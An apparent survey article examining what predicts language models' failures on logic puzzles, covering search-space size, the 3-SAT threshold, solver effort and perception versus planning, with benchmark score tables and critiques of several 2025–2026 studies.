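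Easier versions of a hard problem help a model learn to solve it more than other, easier problems do. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that it already solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster at first but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone, because it mostly got better at what it could already do. Adding versions of the hard problems that included the opening of a solution worked better than any of the mixtures with easier problems.

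## Does the size of the search space predict where models fail?

Language models usually fail more often as a puzzle of a given type gets larger. The number of candidate solutions predicts failure less well when two puzzles have different rules, or when the puzzle-maker changes something other than size. Researchers have therefore tried other measures, such as the number of constraints per variable, the amount of computation an exact solver does, and how regular the solution is.

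### Logic grids of different sizes

A ZebraLogic puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M candidate solutions. The values of each attribute, such as the residents' names or drinks, can go to the houses in N! ways regardless of how the other attributes are arranged, so the total is the product of M factors of N!.

One example from Lin and colleagues has three houses and three attributes, so there are (3!)³ = 216 candidates. The residents are Peter, Eric and Arnold; their drinks are tea, water and milk; and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The table shows how many candidates remain as the six clues are added in a convenient order.

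| Clue added | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| None | 216 |
| Eric drinks milk, and Arnold drinks water (two clues) | 36 |
| Arnold is not in the first house | 24 |
| The milk drinker is not in the second house | 18 |
| The photographer is not in the first house | 12 |
| The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker | 1 |

A solver can find the answer without listing any candidates. The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so Eric can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second, so Eric is in the third and the cook is in the second. The photographer isn't in the first house, so Eric is the photographer and the gardener is in the first. Arnold isn't in the first house, so he is the cook, and Peter, who drinks tea, is the gardener.

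In harder puzzles, the solver Z3 can't fill the grid by deduction alone and has to assume a value. When this leads to a conflict, Z3 identifies which assumptions caused it, adds a rule against that combination, and then backtracks.

Lin and colleagues made 40 puzzles for each of 25 grid sizes. The smallest grid, 2 × 2, has four candidate solutions, and the largest, 6 × 6, has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. For each puzzle, their program listed all the clues that were true of a random solution, then removed clues as long as the solution stayed unique. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that five models solved, grouped by the number of candidates.

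| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every model did worse as the grids grew, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, declined only at much larger grid sizes. The scores for o1 are the best of three runs, which gives it a small advantage. The largest Llama model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the extra parameters helped only on grids with fewer than a million candidates.

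Accuracy also fell as the number of Z3 conflicts rose, and most models solved few puzzles with more than 20 conflicts. On puzzles with fewer than 20, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict. Its output stopped growing at around 30 conflicts, so it may have stopped searching too early on the hardest puzzles. Larger grids tend to have both more candidates and more conflicts, so these results can't show which of the two affects accuracy more.

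Models that usually fail on large grids can sometimes solve them with repeated attempts. GPT-4o solved 2.5% of puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ candidate solutions in one attempt, and 49% when it had 128 attempts and only one had to be right. On the largest grids, the same number of attempts raised its score only from 0.5% to 7%. Researchers disagree about whether scores fall on larger puzzles because models reason poorly or because their output length is limited, a dispute that a later section covers.

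These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably handle larger grids. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, provides indirect evidence for this. GPT-5.5 averaged 83.4% on eight types of puzzle in English, including Sudoku. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.3% on the same puzzles and 12.8% on ZebraLogic, so *NOLLI* is not easier than ZebraLogic for that model.

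### The threshold in 3-SAT

In random 3-SAT formulas, the number of constraints can vary while the number of variables stays fixed. Each constraint, called a clause, has three parts instead of the two in 2-SAT, and at least one must hold. As the number of clauses per variable grows, random formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. For large formulas, this switch happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

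A short calculation gives a rough idea of why there is a switch. A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens for one in eight assignments. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with a great many solutions pull the average up. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, which is right at the threshold, the average is about 10,000 solutions even though roughly half of the formulas have none.

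Exact programs need the most computation near the threshold, for the same reasons that they do on Latin squares where completions become scarce. Three groups of researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models and reached different conclusions.

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy dipped clearly near the threshold. They tested models on about 5,000 formulas, presented either as lists of numbers or as food orders in which each person must get a dish they like or avoid one they dislike. The model had to give an order that satisfied everyone or report that none exists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on the easy formulas on either side of the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also dipped near the threshold, but was still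 higher than the other models' accuracy on the easy formulas.

The formulas had at most ten variables, however, so a program could check every possible assignment (at most 1,024) almost instantly, and none of the formulas is hard in the sense that the theory describes. A model could also do well away from the threshold without solving anything, because formulas far below it have many satisfying assignments and "no solution" is almost always the right answer far above it. Neither shortcut works near the threshold. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate long inputs with having no solution.

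The 2-SAT results support this explanation. Random 2-SAT formulas switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at one clause per variable, but fast methods solve them at any ratio of clauses to variables. Most of the models still became less accurate near the switch, even though 2-SAT has no jump in difficulty there comparable to 3-SAT's. DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfect at every ratio. Its accuracy on 3-SAT also depended little on how many assignments satisfied the formula, whereas the other models did better on formulas with more solutions.

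Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, argue that the threshold matters to solvers but hardly at all to a person or a language model reasoning step by step. They train small models on logical formulas, from easy to hard, and needed a way to put the formulas in order. For a formula with k variables and l clauses of n parts each, they estimate difficulty as

D = log₂ k + 2 log₂ l − n + k/n.

A formula with five variables and five three-part clauses has D = 5.6, and one with eight clauses has D = 7.0. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 36.7% of the first kind and 20.3% of the second. Across difficulty levels, a straight line in D accounted for 71% and 72% of the variation in two models' scores (R² = 0.707 and 0.724). The scores are averages over many formulas with the same D, so they hide any differences between those formulas.

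For three-part clauses, D rises with every added variable or clause, so it is essentially a measure of size. It has no peak at the threshold, possibly in part because Liu and colleagues used only formulas that have a solution. A model can't score on these by answering that there is no solution, a shortcut that makes heavily constrained formulas look easy.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) argue that ordinary accuracy can't settle the question. They gave twelve models random formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at the low end of that range, where almost every formula has a solution, and close to zero at the high end, where almost none does. GPT-5 and o1 were the main exceptions.

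Zhang and colleagues therefore tested matched pairs. They took a formula with no solution and made it solvable with one small edit, such as changing "x" to "not x" in a single clause. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% accuracy but a paired score of zero, and one that guesses between the two answers with equal probability gets a paired score of 25%.

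Paired scores were close to 100% on pairs with five or ten variables. By 25 variables, most models without long reasoning had paired scores below 20%, although their accuracy was still around 50%. Such scores are worse than flipping a coin, but a model would score only 16% if it ignored the formula and answered "satisfiable" 80% of the time. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished.

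| Study | Variables | Formulas | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues | Up to 10 | With and without solutions | Accuracy dips near the threshold |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 in the examples above | All with solutions | Scores fall as size grows, with no special role for the threshold |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 to 140 | Random, then matched pairs | Accuracy mostly reflects a preference for one answer |

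These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The formulas in the matched pairs all had about 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, so the decline in paired scores came from size, as Liu and colleagues would predict. The dip that Hazra and colleagues found may show where the shortcuts stop working. The two studies that used random formulas do disagree about heavily constrained formulas, on which models recovered in one study but scored almost nothing in the other. The models may have been biased toward different answers in the two tests because of either the wording or the number of variables.

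Two studies also looked at how hard models work near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues asked models to report how many choices they had tried, and the reported numbers did not peak there as a solver's do. But a model may not report its own work accurately. Hazra and colleagues instead measured the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which did increase near the threshold.

### Solver effort on railway puzzles

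Solver effort partly predicts failure for some of the strongest models of late 2026. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Planning* on 1,000 puzzles based on the computer game Railbound. The model sees a picture of a board with numbered cars and adds pieces of track so that every car reaches the engine in the right order. All the cars move at once, one cell per step, and must not collide. A simulator runs the finished layout. If the layout fails, the model sees images of what went wrong and can try again, up to five attempts in total.

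To measure effort, Li and colleagues wrote an exact solver that runs the same simulator. Whenever a car is about to enter an empty cell, the solver tries each piece that could go there, and each choice counts as a search node. The solver needed at most 1,000 nodes to find a solution for 598 puzzles (the easy group) and more than 100,000 for another 102 (the hard group). GPT-6.1 Sol solved 98.2% of the easy group and 55.9% of the hard group. GPT-6 Astra solved 94.5% and 46.1%.

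Puzzles that were similarly hard for the solver could differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Among those that needed between 1,000 and 100,000 nodes, the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra solved 76% when the cars' routes shared at most two cells of track, but only 4% when they shared more than twelve. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 100% and 80%.

Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each property of a puzzle changes the odds of success when the others stay the same. They included search effort (on a logarithmic scale), board size, track budget, number of cars, length of the run, and two measures of how routes interact, which were shared cells and traffic in opposite directions. For Terra, an increase of one standard deviation in shared cells cut the odds of success to about 33% of their previous value, compared with 44% for search effort and 46% for opposing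 traffic. For Sol, search effort mattered most, cutting the odds to 32%, while opposing traffic cut them to 64%.

A piece of track that suits one car can block or redirect another, so when cars share a route, the solver has to consider them together. An exact program gets their combined movement from the simulator at every step, whereas a language model has to work it out itself. The models' mistakes fit this explanation. Derailments caused 66.5% of Terra's failed first attempts, so it often failed even to connect a car to the engine. Collisions, cars arriving in the wrong order, and cars entering the wrong engine caused 47.0% of Sol's failures.

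The two measures of route interaction come from a single reference solution for each puzzle. If another solution keeps the cars further apart, the measures overstate how much the routes have to interact.

### The order in which pieces go in

The order in which a program fills the positions can greatly change how much work it does on the same puzzle. In the four-tile puzzle with P fixed, the search took 40 placements because it started at the top-right corner, next to P. If it starts at the bottom-right corner, which doesn't touch P, it can't rule out any of the 12 possible placements there. For each of the 12, it tries eight placements at the top right, which makes 96, and four of those fit both neighbours. For each of these four, it tries four placements in the last corner, so the total is 12 + 96 + 16 = 124. That is about three times as many placements, with the same candidates, constraints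 and answer.

In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025) studied this effect on the Soma cube, a wooden puzzle with seven pieces, each made of three or four small cubes. The pieces fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 240 ways, not counting rotations and reflections. The partly built cubes in their sample had on average about 29 legal ways to add another piece, and the number fell quickly as the cube filled up.

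They compared search programs by their effective branching factor, b. This is the number of branches that every node in a regular search tree would need for the tree to have as many nodes as the actual search:

1 + b + b² + … + b⁶ = number of nodes.

Small differences in b greatly change the amount of work. A search with b = 10 has 1,111,111 nodes, while one with b = 5 has 19,531.

The simplest program put pieces in random empty places and soon reached dead ends because this left gaps that no piece could fill. Another filled the cube in a fixed order from one corner, and most of its backtracking came at the last piece. A third filled the empty cell with the fewest possible placements first. Kardeş and colleagues also made programs that abandoned a cube as soon as it had an isolated gap of one or two cells, since every piece fills at least three.

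The two changes that saved the most work were checking for such gaps and starting from stored, partly built cubes that lead to many solutions. Finding these cubes takes a long search beforehand, so the second change moves some of the work earlier instead of removing it.

A language model may place the pieces in a different order from the solver, so the solver's count of search nodes can describe a search the model never carries out. The size of the puzzle's description is no more reliable, because it depends on how the puzzle is encoded. The Soma cube has only seven pieces, but the logical formula Kardeş and colleagues wrote for it has more than 150,000 clauses.

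### Harder puzzles that are no larger

Choi and colleagues set the difficulty of their puzzles by adjusting the settings of each puzzle generator until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. They then checked whether an obvious measure of size had increased from easy to hard. It had increased in eight of the 15 puzzle types, stayed the same or changed irregularly in five, and decreased in two.

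| Puzzle | Obvious measure of size, easy to hard | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 9 × 9 grid throughout | Givens fell from 41 to 33 |
| Dice scoring | 12 rounds throughout | Taking the best score each round cost more points |
| English cipher | Answer fell from 20–24 letters to 6–10 | A second layer of encryption |
| Korean family terms | Chain of relations fell from 4–5 steps to 2–3 | Irrelevant remarks rose from 15 to 112 |

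Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others that the size of the search space doesn't predict failure. Removing eight givens from a Sudoku leaves 48 empty cells instead of 40. If each empty cell can hold any of nine digits, the number of candidate solutions grows by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. The search space grows while the grid stays the same size, so Sudoku shows only that grid size is a poor predictor. The family puzzles have shorter chains but much longer prompts, so their size depends on whether one measures the chain or the prompt.

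The dice puzzle is a clearer exception. The model assigns each round to a scoring category to get the highest total. If every round needs a different category, there are 12! ways to do this at every level of difficulty. A puzzle counts as hard if making the obvious choice in each round gives a total at least 30 points below the best possible. A model that never looks ahead can do well on the easy puzzles but not on the hard ones.

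Choi and colleagues could make a puzzle harder without making it larger, but they chose which settings to change, so the result does not show that adding candidates has no effect. The ordering also mostly held for other models. When three models that solved almost nothing are excluded, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) contains 300 puzzles of 20 types, and the typical board has 100 cells for nearly every type. In both norinori and heyawake, the solver decides which cells to shade, so a 100-cell board has about 2¹⁰⁰ candidate solutions. Yet the best model solved every norinori puzzle and only 6.7% of the heyawake ones. Norinori's rules concern neighbouring cells and small regions, whereas heyawake also restricts long lines of unshaded cells that cross several regions. Rules that connect distant parts of the board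 may be harder for models to follow.

*Pencil Puzzle Benchmark*, Approximate Labs' March 2026 release announcement, reports a top score of 56.0%, which GPT-5.2 achieved on a subset of 84 puzzles at its highest reasoning effort, with tools for making moves and checking the board. Without the tools, it solved 20.2% of the same puzzles. The GPT-6 models came out later, so this score doesn't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Some failures had nothing to do with the puzzle. When GPT-5.2 had to answer each of the 300 puzzles in a single response at the highest effort, 35% of its requests ended without an answer, most of them after two to three hours.

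Waugh also tested which properties of a puzzle predict how often models solve it. The number of moves in the solution explained 9.2% of the variation, while the compressibility of the list of moves explained 38.5%. Waugh measured compressibility by running the list through a standard compression program and dividing the compressed size by the original size. The proposed explanation is that a model can continue a repetitive solution once it has found the pattern, while an irregular solution requires a new decision at every step.

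The compression result is hard to interpret. Waugh describes solutions with a high ratio as repetitive, but repetitive lists shrink the most and should have a low ratio. Short lists tend to have high ratios because they contain little repetition to compress. If the puzzles with high ratios are the easier ones, as Waugh's explanation implies, this may be partly because their solutions are short. The ratio could then be another measure of length. A straight-line fit to the number of moves could miss some of the effect of length, because solve rates can't fall below zero.

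Adding the area of the board to the compression ratio raised the explained variation only from 38.5% to 41.5%. This is a weak test of size, since most of the boards have about the same area. Also adding the type of puzzle raised the explained variation to 62.1%, so the rules of a puzzle helped to predict failure even after Waugh accounted for area and compression.

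## Do models fail at the search or at reading the puzzle?

A model that can't make out the pieces of a puzzle will fail however small the search space is. The 2025 version of MARBLE couldn't distinguish this failure from poor searching, because the best model's score rose from 0% to 72% after three changes were made at once. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2026 to vary a puzzle's description and the length of its solution independently.

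### Three games, each easy and hard

The model now plays one move at a time and sees the result of each move before choosing the next. There are three games:

- In CUBE, it places the missing pieces of the cube. After each placement, it sees the updated cube and a list of edges that clash.
- In MAZE, it has to reach a target on a 7 × 7 board of corridor tiles. It can walk along open corridors or push a spare tile into a row or column, which shifts the whole line and ejects the tile at the far end.
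- In BLOX, it rolls a 1 × 1 × 2 block across a platform until the block stands upright on a goal cell. Some tiles collapse after the block leaves them, and others lift it to a second level.

| Game | Easy: shortest solution | Hard: shortest solution | Moves allowed (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 2 missing pieces | 4 missing pieces | 4 / 8 |
| MAZE | 2 turns (push and walk) | 4 turns | 6 / 12 |
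| BLOX | 10 rolls | 16 rolls | 16 / 24 |

The easy version also supplies a symbolic state with the picture, while the hard version supplies only the picture.

The appendix mentions flips as another way to control the cube's difficulty, but its list of settings gives only the number of missing pieces. Flips probably occur in both versions. In the sample prompt for an easy puzzle, the edge numbers run clockwise on two of the four given pieces and anticlockwise on the other two, so two of them must be flipped. If the missing pieces can be flipped too, the easy cube has 128 candidates and the hard one has 98,304, or 768 times as many.

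The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by ten models and by eight people with experience of spatial puzzles.

| Player | CUBE easy | MAZE easy | BLOX easy | CUBE hard | MAZE hard | BLOX hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 85.0 | 78.8 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
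| Gemma-4-31B | 42.5 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.8 | 40.2 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.6 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4 did better than the people on all three easy games, but no model solved a single hard cube. The people scored only 1.6 points lower on the hard cube than on the easy one, a drop that means little because their hard-cube scores varied widely (the standard deviation was 23.3 points). They worked from pictures, so for them the hard cube mainly meant placing two more pieces.

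The three closed models' cube scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model may have been tested on as few as 15 easy puzzles. A model that scores zero out of 15 could still have a true success rate of up to 18%, but all ten models would be very unlikely to score zero if several of them could solve the hard cube that often.

### Separating the two changes

Jiang and colleagues tested two of the best open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Kimi-K2.6, on all four combinations to separate the effect of longer solutions from that of the missing symbolic state. The table gives their average success over the three games.

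| What the model receives | Gemma, short (%) | Gemma, long (%) | Kimi, short (%) | Kimi, long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and symbolic state | 50.7 | 28.5 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Picture only | 3.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

When given the symbolic state, Kimi scored just as well on puzzles with longer solutions, but Gemma's score fell by almost half. Without it, both models failed even most of the puzzles with short solutions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the major bottleneck is turning a picture into an exact description of the puzzle.

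The conclusion is well supported for Kimi but less so for Gemma on the cube. Gemma solved 42.5% of the short cube puzzles when given the symbolic state. Doubling the number of missing pieces reduced this to 7.0%, and removing the symbolic state reduced it to 5.0%, so the two changes lowered its score by about the same amount.

The comparison also depends on the size of each change. The symbolic state is either complete or absent, whereas the cube's horizon only grows from two missing pieces to four. Kimi might have failed with all six missing. A longer horizon in CUBE also means fewer given pieces, so the number of candidates grows along with the number of moves.

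The failures on the hard games also cannot be divided between search and reading. Removing the symbolic state lowered Gemma's score by 47 points on the short puzzles but only 28 on the long ones, because Gemma already failed many of the long ones with the symbolic state. Similarly, a model that cannot read the puzzles already fails most of the short ones, so making them longer can barely lower its score.

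On the cube, the scores from pictures alone are about what guessing would give. Suppose a guesser tries random placements without repeating any, and keeps each piece in place once its edges don't clash. If every wrong placement causes a clash, the guesser will solve a puzzle with two missing pieces within four moves 6 times in 128, or 4.7% of the time. Gemma scored 5.0% and Kimi 4.2%. This comparison assumes that the model still receives the list of clashes when it has only the picture. With four missing pieces and eight moves, the guesser's chance is at most 70 in 98,304, or 0.07%, so Gemma's 7.0% with the symbolic state is far better than guessing.

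The experiment did not include GPT-5.4, so that model's fall from 93.3% to zero could have either cause. Jiang and colleagues ran each test only once because of the cost. They did not vary flips separately from missing pieces, so the results can't show how much harder flips alone make the cube.

### What models can read from a picture

Jiang and colleagues tested reading without planning by asking models to copy a picture into symbols. For CUBE, the model wrote a single piece as a 5 × 5 array. For MAZE, it gave the type and rotation of all 49 tiles, and for BLOX, it wrote out the platform. People got at least 98% of the cells right in every game, while GPT-5.4 got 70.4% on CUBE, 50.6% on MAZE and 67.6% on BLOX.

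As with the 2025 models, GPT-5.4's CUBE score is close to the 68% to 71% that comes from filling in the nine central squares and guessing the rest. It could therefore have reached this score while barely detecting the notches on the edges. Its MAZE score looks worse but shows more skill, because a random guess among the ten possible answers for each tile would be right only about 10% of the time.

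Part of the difficulty comes from the angle of the drawing, since CUBE and BLOX use slanted three-dimensional views. When Jiang and colleagues drew the same objects flat, from directly above, models' accuracy rose from 67–73% to 80–99% on CUBE and from 59–68% to 79–100% on BLOX. People did equally well with both views. The angle can't explain the errors on MAZE, though, because its board is already flat.

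Even at 99% accuracy, a model would read all six pieces of a cube perfectly only about 22% of the time, if its errors are independent and all on the borders. Other tasks, such as judging whether a photographed jigsaw piece is the right way round, need much less precision.

Writing code to analyse the image also helped on MAZE, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 17.8% to 80.0%. Gemini repeatedly cropped the tiles, sampled pixels along their edges and adjusted its thresholds. Its programs therefore extracted information from the picture that it had missed by looking. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained only 5 to 10 points.

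These tests measure copying, and a better copy may not lead to a solution. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed how puzzles were drawn and counted how many were solved. Solving a puzzle from their benchmark, SPaRC, requires drawing a path across a grid that follows rules given by symbols on the board. Some versions had coordinates printed on the cells or words such as "star" in place of the symbols, but the rules and the solution stayed the same.

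The best annotated picture raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 14.4% to 48.4%, and Gemma-4-31B's from 2.2% to 26.2%. On the original picture, Qwen recognised the end of the path only 48% of the time and gaps in the grid 21% of the time. With the added labels, it recognised both every time but still failed more than half of the puzzles. All the models did worse as the puzzles became harder, and two weaker models scored below 1% with every version of the picture.

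Qwen's 48.4% was also higher than its 38.0% on a version written entirely as text. A score with a symbolic state is therefore not an upper limit on what a model could do if it read the picture perfectly, because the text may itself be hard to use. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a more extreme example, but the evidence is much weaker because it comes from a single trial on one game level. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of moves when it received the board as raw numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 moves when it received a picture.

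Models usually solve mazes better from text than from pictures. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 100 mazes, each as a picture and as a correct grid of characters. At the same low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2% from pictures and 80% from text, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% and 90%. The models' written reasoning shows why they did worse with pictures. They copied each picture into a grid before searching it step by step, and the copy was often wrong. In one case, Opus 4.6 turned a 9 × 9 maze into an 11 × 11 one and found a path that ran through walls.

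Models using this strategy spend output on both reading and searching. Given the same pictures, GPT-5.4 solved 12% of the mazes with reasoning turned off and 91% with reasoning at a medium setting. The extra reasoning may have helped the model search, but it also gave the model room to copy the maze first. In MARBLE, by contrast, GPT-5.4 wrote less on the hard cube, where it had only the picture, than on the easy one (about 5,200 tokens per turn compared with 13,700). Jiang and colleagues suggest that models have little to reason about when they can't work out the current position.

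### Errors that remain when the model has a description

Models fail some puzzles even when given the symbolic state. Jiang and colleagues sorted the failed attempts at the easy games into four groups. Gemma's most common failure was inefficient search (39.9%), such as looping until it ran out of moves, followed by errors in working out what a move would do (32.4%). Kimi made more errors about the effects of moves (44.4%) than in search (29.2%). The remaining failures for both models were illegal moves and failures to use feedback.

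Kimi's percentages are averages over the three games, and it failed only 1% of the easy BLOX puzzles, so a third of each average rests on very few failed attempts. Some of its failures on the cube may also come from its output limit, since it averaged 32,538 tokens per turn there, just below the stated maximum of 32,768. If the limit applied as stated, most turns must have reached it, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 82%.

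*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) added errors on purpose to test which ones cause failure. Counting errors doesn't show this, because a model may recover from a mistake or make it only after its attempt has already gone wrong. The benchmark has 900 puzzles of six types, all written as grids of characters, so no model has to read a picture. The best of nine models, GPT-5 mini, solved 71% of the easy puzzles and 24% of the hard ones.

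The researchers first had a language model label the errors in DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning. They then gave DeepSeek about 15% of a correct solution, altered to contain one kind of error, and asked it to continue. They did this with two types of puzzle, Bridges and Undead. In Bridges, the solver joins numbered islands with the right number of bridges. In Undead, the solver places monsters among mirrors so that the number visible from each edge is correct. The table shows how common each error was in failed attempts across five types of puzzle, and how much adding it changed the success rate.

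| Error | Failed attempts with it (%) | Effect on Bridges (points) | Effect on Undead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong branch for several steps | 32 | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Breaking a rule | 4 | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Losing track of the board | 18 | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeating the same reasoning | 33 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Repetition was common but harmless, so it is probably a by-product of searching. Rule-breaking did cause harm, though it was rare. In that case the altered board matched the moves listed before it, so DeepSeek could notice the problem only by checking the rules. When the board disagreed with the listed moves, DeepSeek could compare the two and sometimes recover. On Bridges, the effect of this mismatch was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

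Breaking a rule does great damage, but if the labels are right, it is so rare that preventing it would rescue at most about 4% of the failed attempts. Following a wrong branch is both common and harmful, so it is a better candidate for the main cause of failure. But the test of that harm replaced the correct moves with a wrong branch instead of adding it after them, so some of the 20.8-point drop may come from losing the help of the correct moves.

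Maniparambil and colleagues nevertheless place the main bottleneck earlier, in extracting constraints from the grid. A single token can cover parts of two neighbouring cells, so rows of equal length may be split into different numbers of tokens. Writing each cell as a separate number avoids this, and it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges from 58.0% to 95.3% and DeepSeek's on Galaxies, a puzzle about symmetrical regions, from 1.3% to 29.3%. The puzzles were the same, so these models must have been failing partly because of how the board was written. On Undead, however, the same change cut DeepSeek's score from 44.0% to 18.0%.

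The other evidence comes from a program that keeps track of the board for the model. On request, it lists the bridges each island still needs, the legal moves and the islands already connected, but it doesn't suggest a move. DeepSeek solved 50% of the hard Bridges puzzles with this program and 40% without it. Adding a text drawing of the board did not help.

The gain is only five puzzles out of 50, which could easily be chance. The program also prevented illegal boards, which had made up half of the answers. Most of those answers became legal but still wrong, so illegal boards were not the main obstacle. On hard Bridges, DeepSeek therefore still had trouble finding the solution after the program had extracted the constraints.

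### Handing the planning to a solver

MARBLE supplies the description and leaves models to plan. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse with the Rubik's Cube by giving models a program that finds the shortest solution. The models still have to determine the colours of all 54 stickers and pass them to the program.

The model received the cube in one of four forms: a string of 54 letters, a picture of all six faces unfolded, a view of one face at a time, or a view of three faces from a corner. In the last two, it could change its viewpoint to see the rest of the cube. Short puzzles needed 1 to 4 turns to solve, and long ones needed 8 to 20.

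Without the solver, no model solved any long puzzle in any form. GPT-5, the best model, solved 75% of the short puzzles from the string and 20% from the unfolded picture. It could write code, and on the long puzzles it simulated an average of about 438,000 turns. But a Rubik's Cube has more than 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, and GPT-5's programs did not rule out enough of them.

Gao and colleagues tested two versions of the solver. One required the stickers in its own order, so the model had to work out how the two layouts corresponded. The other converted between the layouts automatically. The table shows GPT-5's success on the long puzzles.

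| What the model sees | No solver (%) | Solver with its own format (%) | Solver that converts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of letters | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Unfolded picture | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| One face at a time | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Three faces from a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cube was given as a string, GPT-5's only difficulty was planning, which the solver handled. The solver did not help with the corner view because GPT-5 could not reconstruct the cube from the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also reached 100% from the string but stayed at zero on the long puzzles with every kind of picture.

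Either failure can therefore produce a score of zero on its own, and removing one may only reveal the other. Planning would look like the bottleneck in a test that gave these models only the string, but reading would if they had the solver and a picture instead. Gao and colleagues attribute GPT-5's success with single faces to its ability to treat each one as a regular grid, which the slanted corner view prevents. The gap between the two views resembles the one between flat and slanted drawings in MARBLE. The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 puzzles per test. If so, a model that scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

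*SpaceAct* (2026) tests models on three-dimensional building and movement tasks. It reports that the three best models succeeded 90.6% of the time on selected hard tasks when they had both a plan and the exact positions of the objects. The models received the plan alone first, then the plan with the positions, so the test shows how much exact positions help a model that already has a plan, but not how much they help a model without one.

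### Results from newer models

The models in MARBLE date from May 2026 or earlier, and some newer ones read puzzles well enough that planning has become the clearer weakness. On the railway puzzles described earlier, GPT-6.1 Terra copied 97.2% of the boards exactly. Given a correct layout as text, it correctly predicted all four requested future states in 91.3% of cases. But Li and colleagues found that only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked.

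Giving Terra the exact board as text, as the easy version of MARBLE does, helped only modestly. If misreading had been the main problem, the text should have helped much more. Predicting how a given layout will run is also easier than finding one that works, because the model has to follow only one set of tracks instead of choosing among many.

Terra had as much trouble repairing a layout as designing one. After each of 417 failed first attempts, it saw pictures of what had gone wrong and tried again. The new layout fixed the reported fault 175 times but solved the puzzle only 43 times, so most of these fixes left or created another fault. Among stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 59.5% of a separate set of 200 hard puzzles within five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39.5%.

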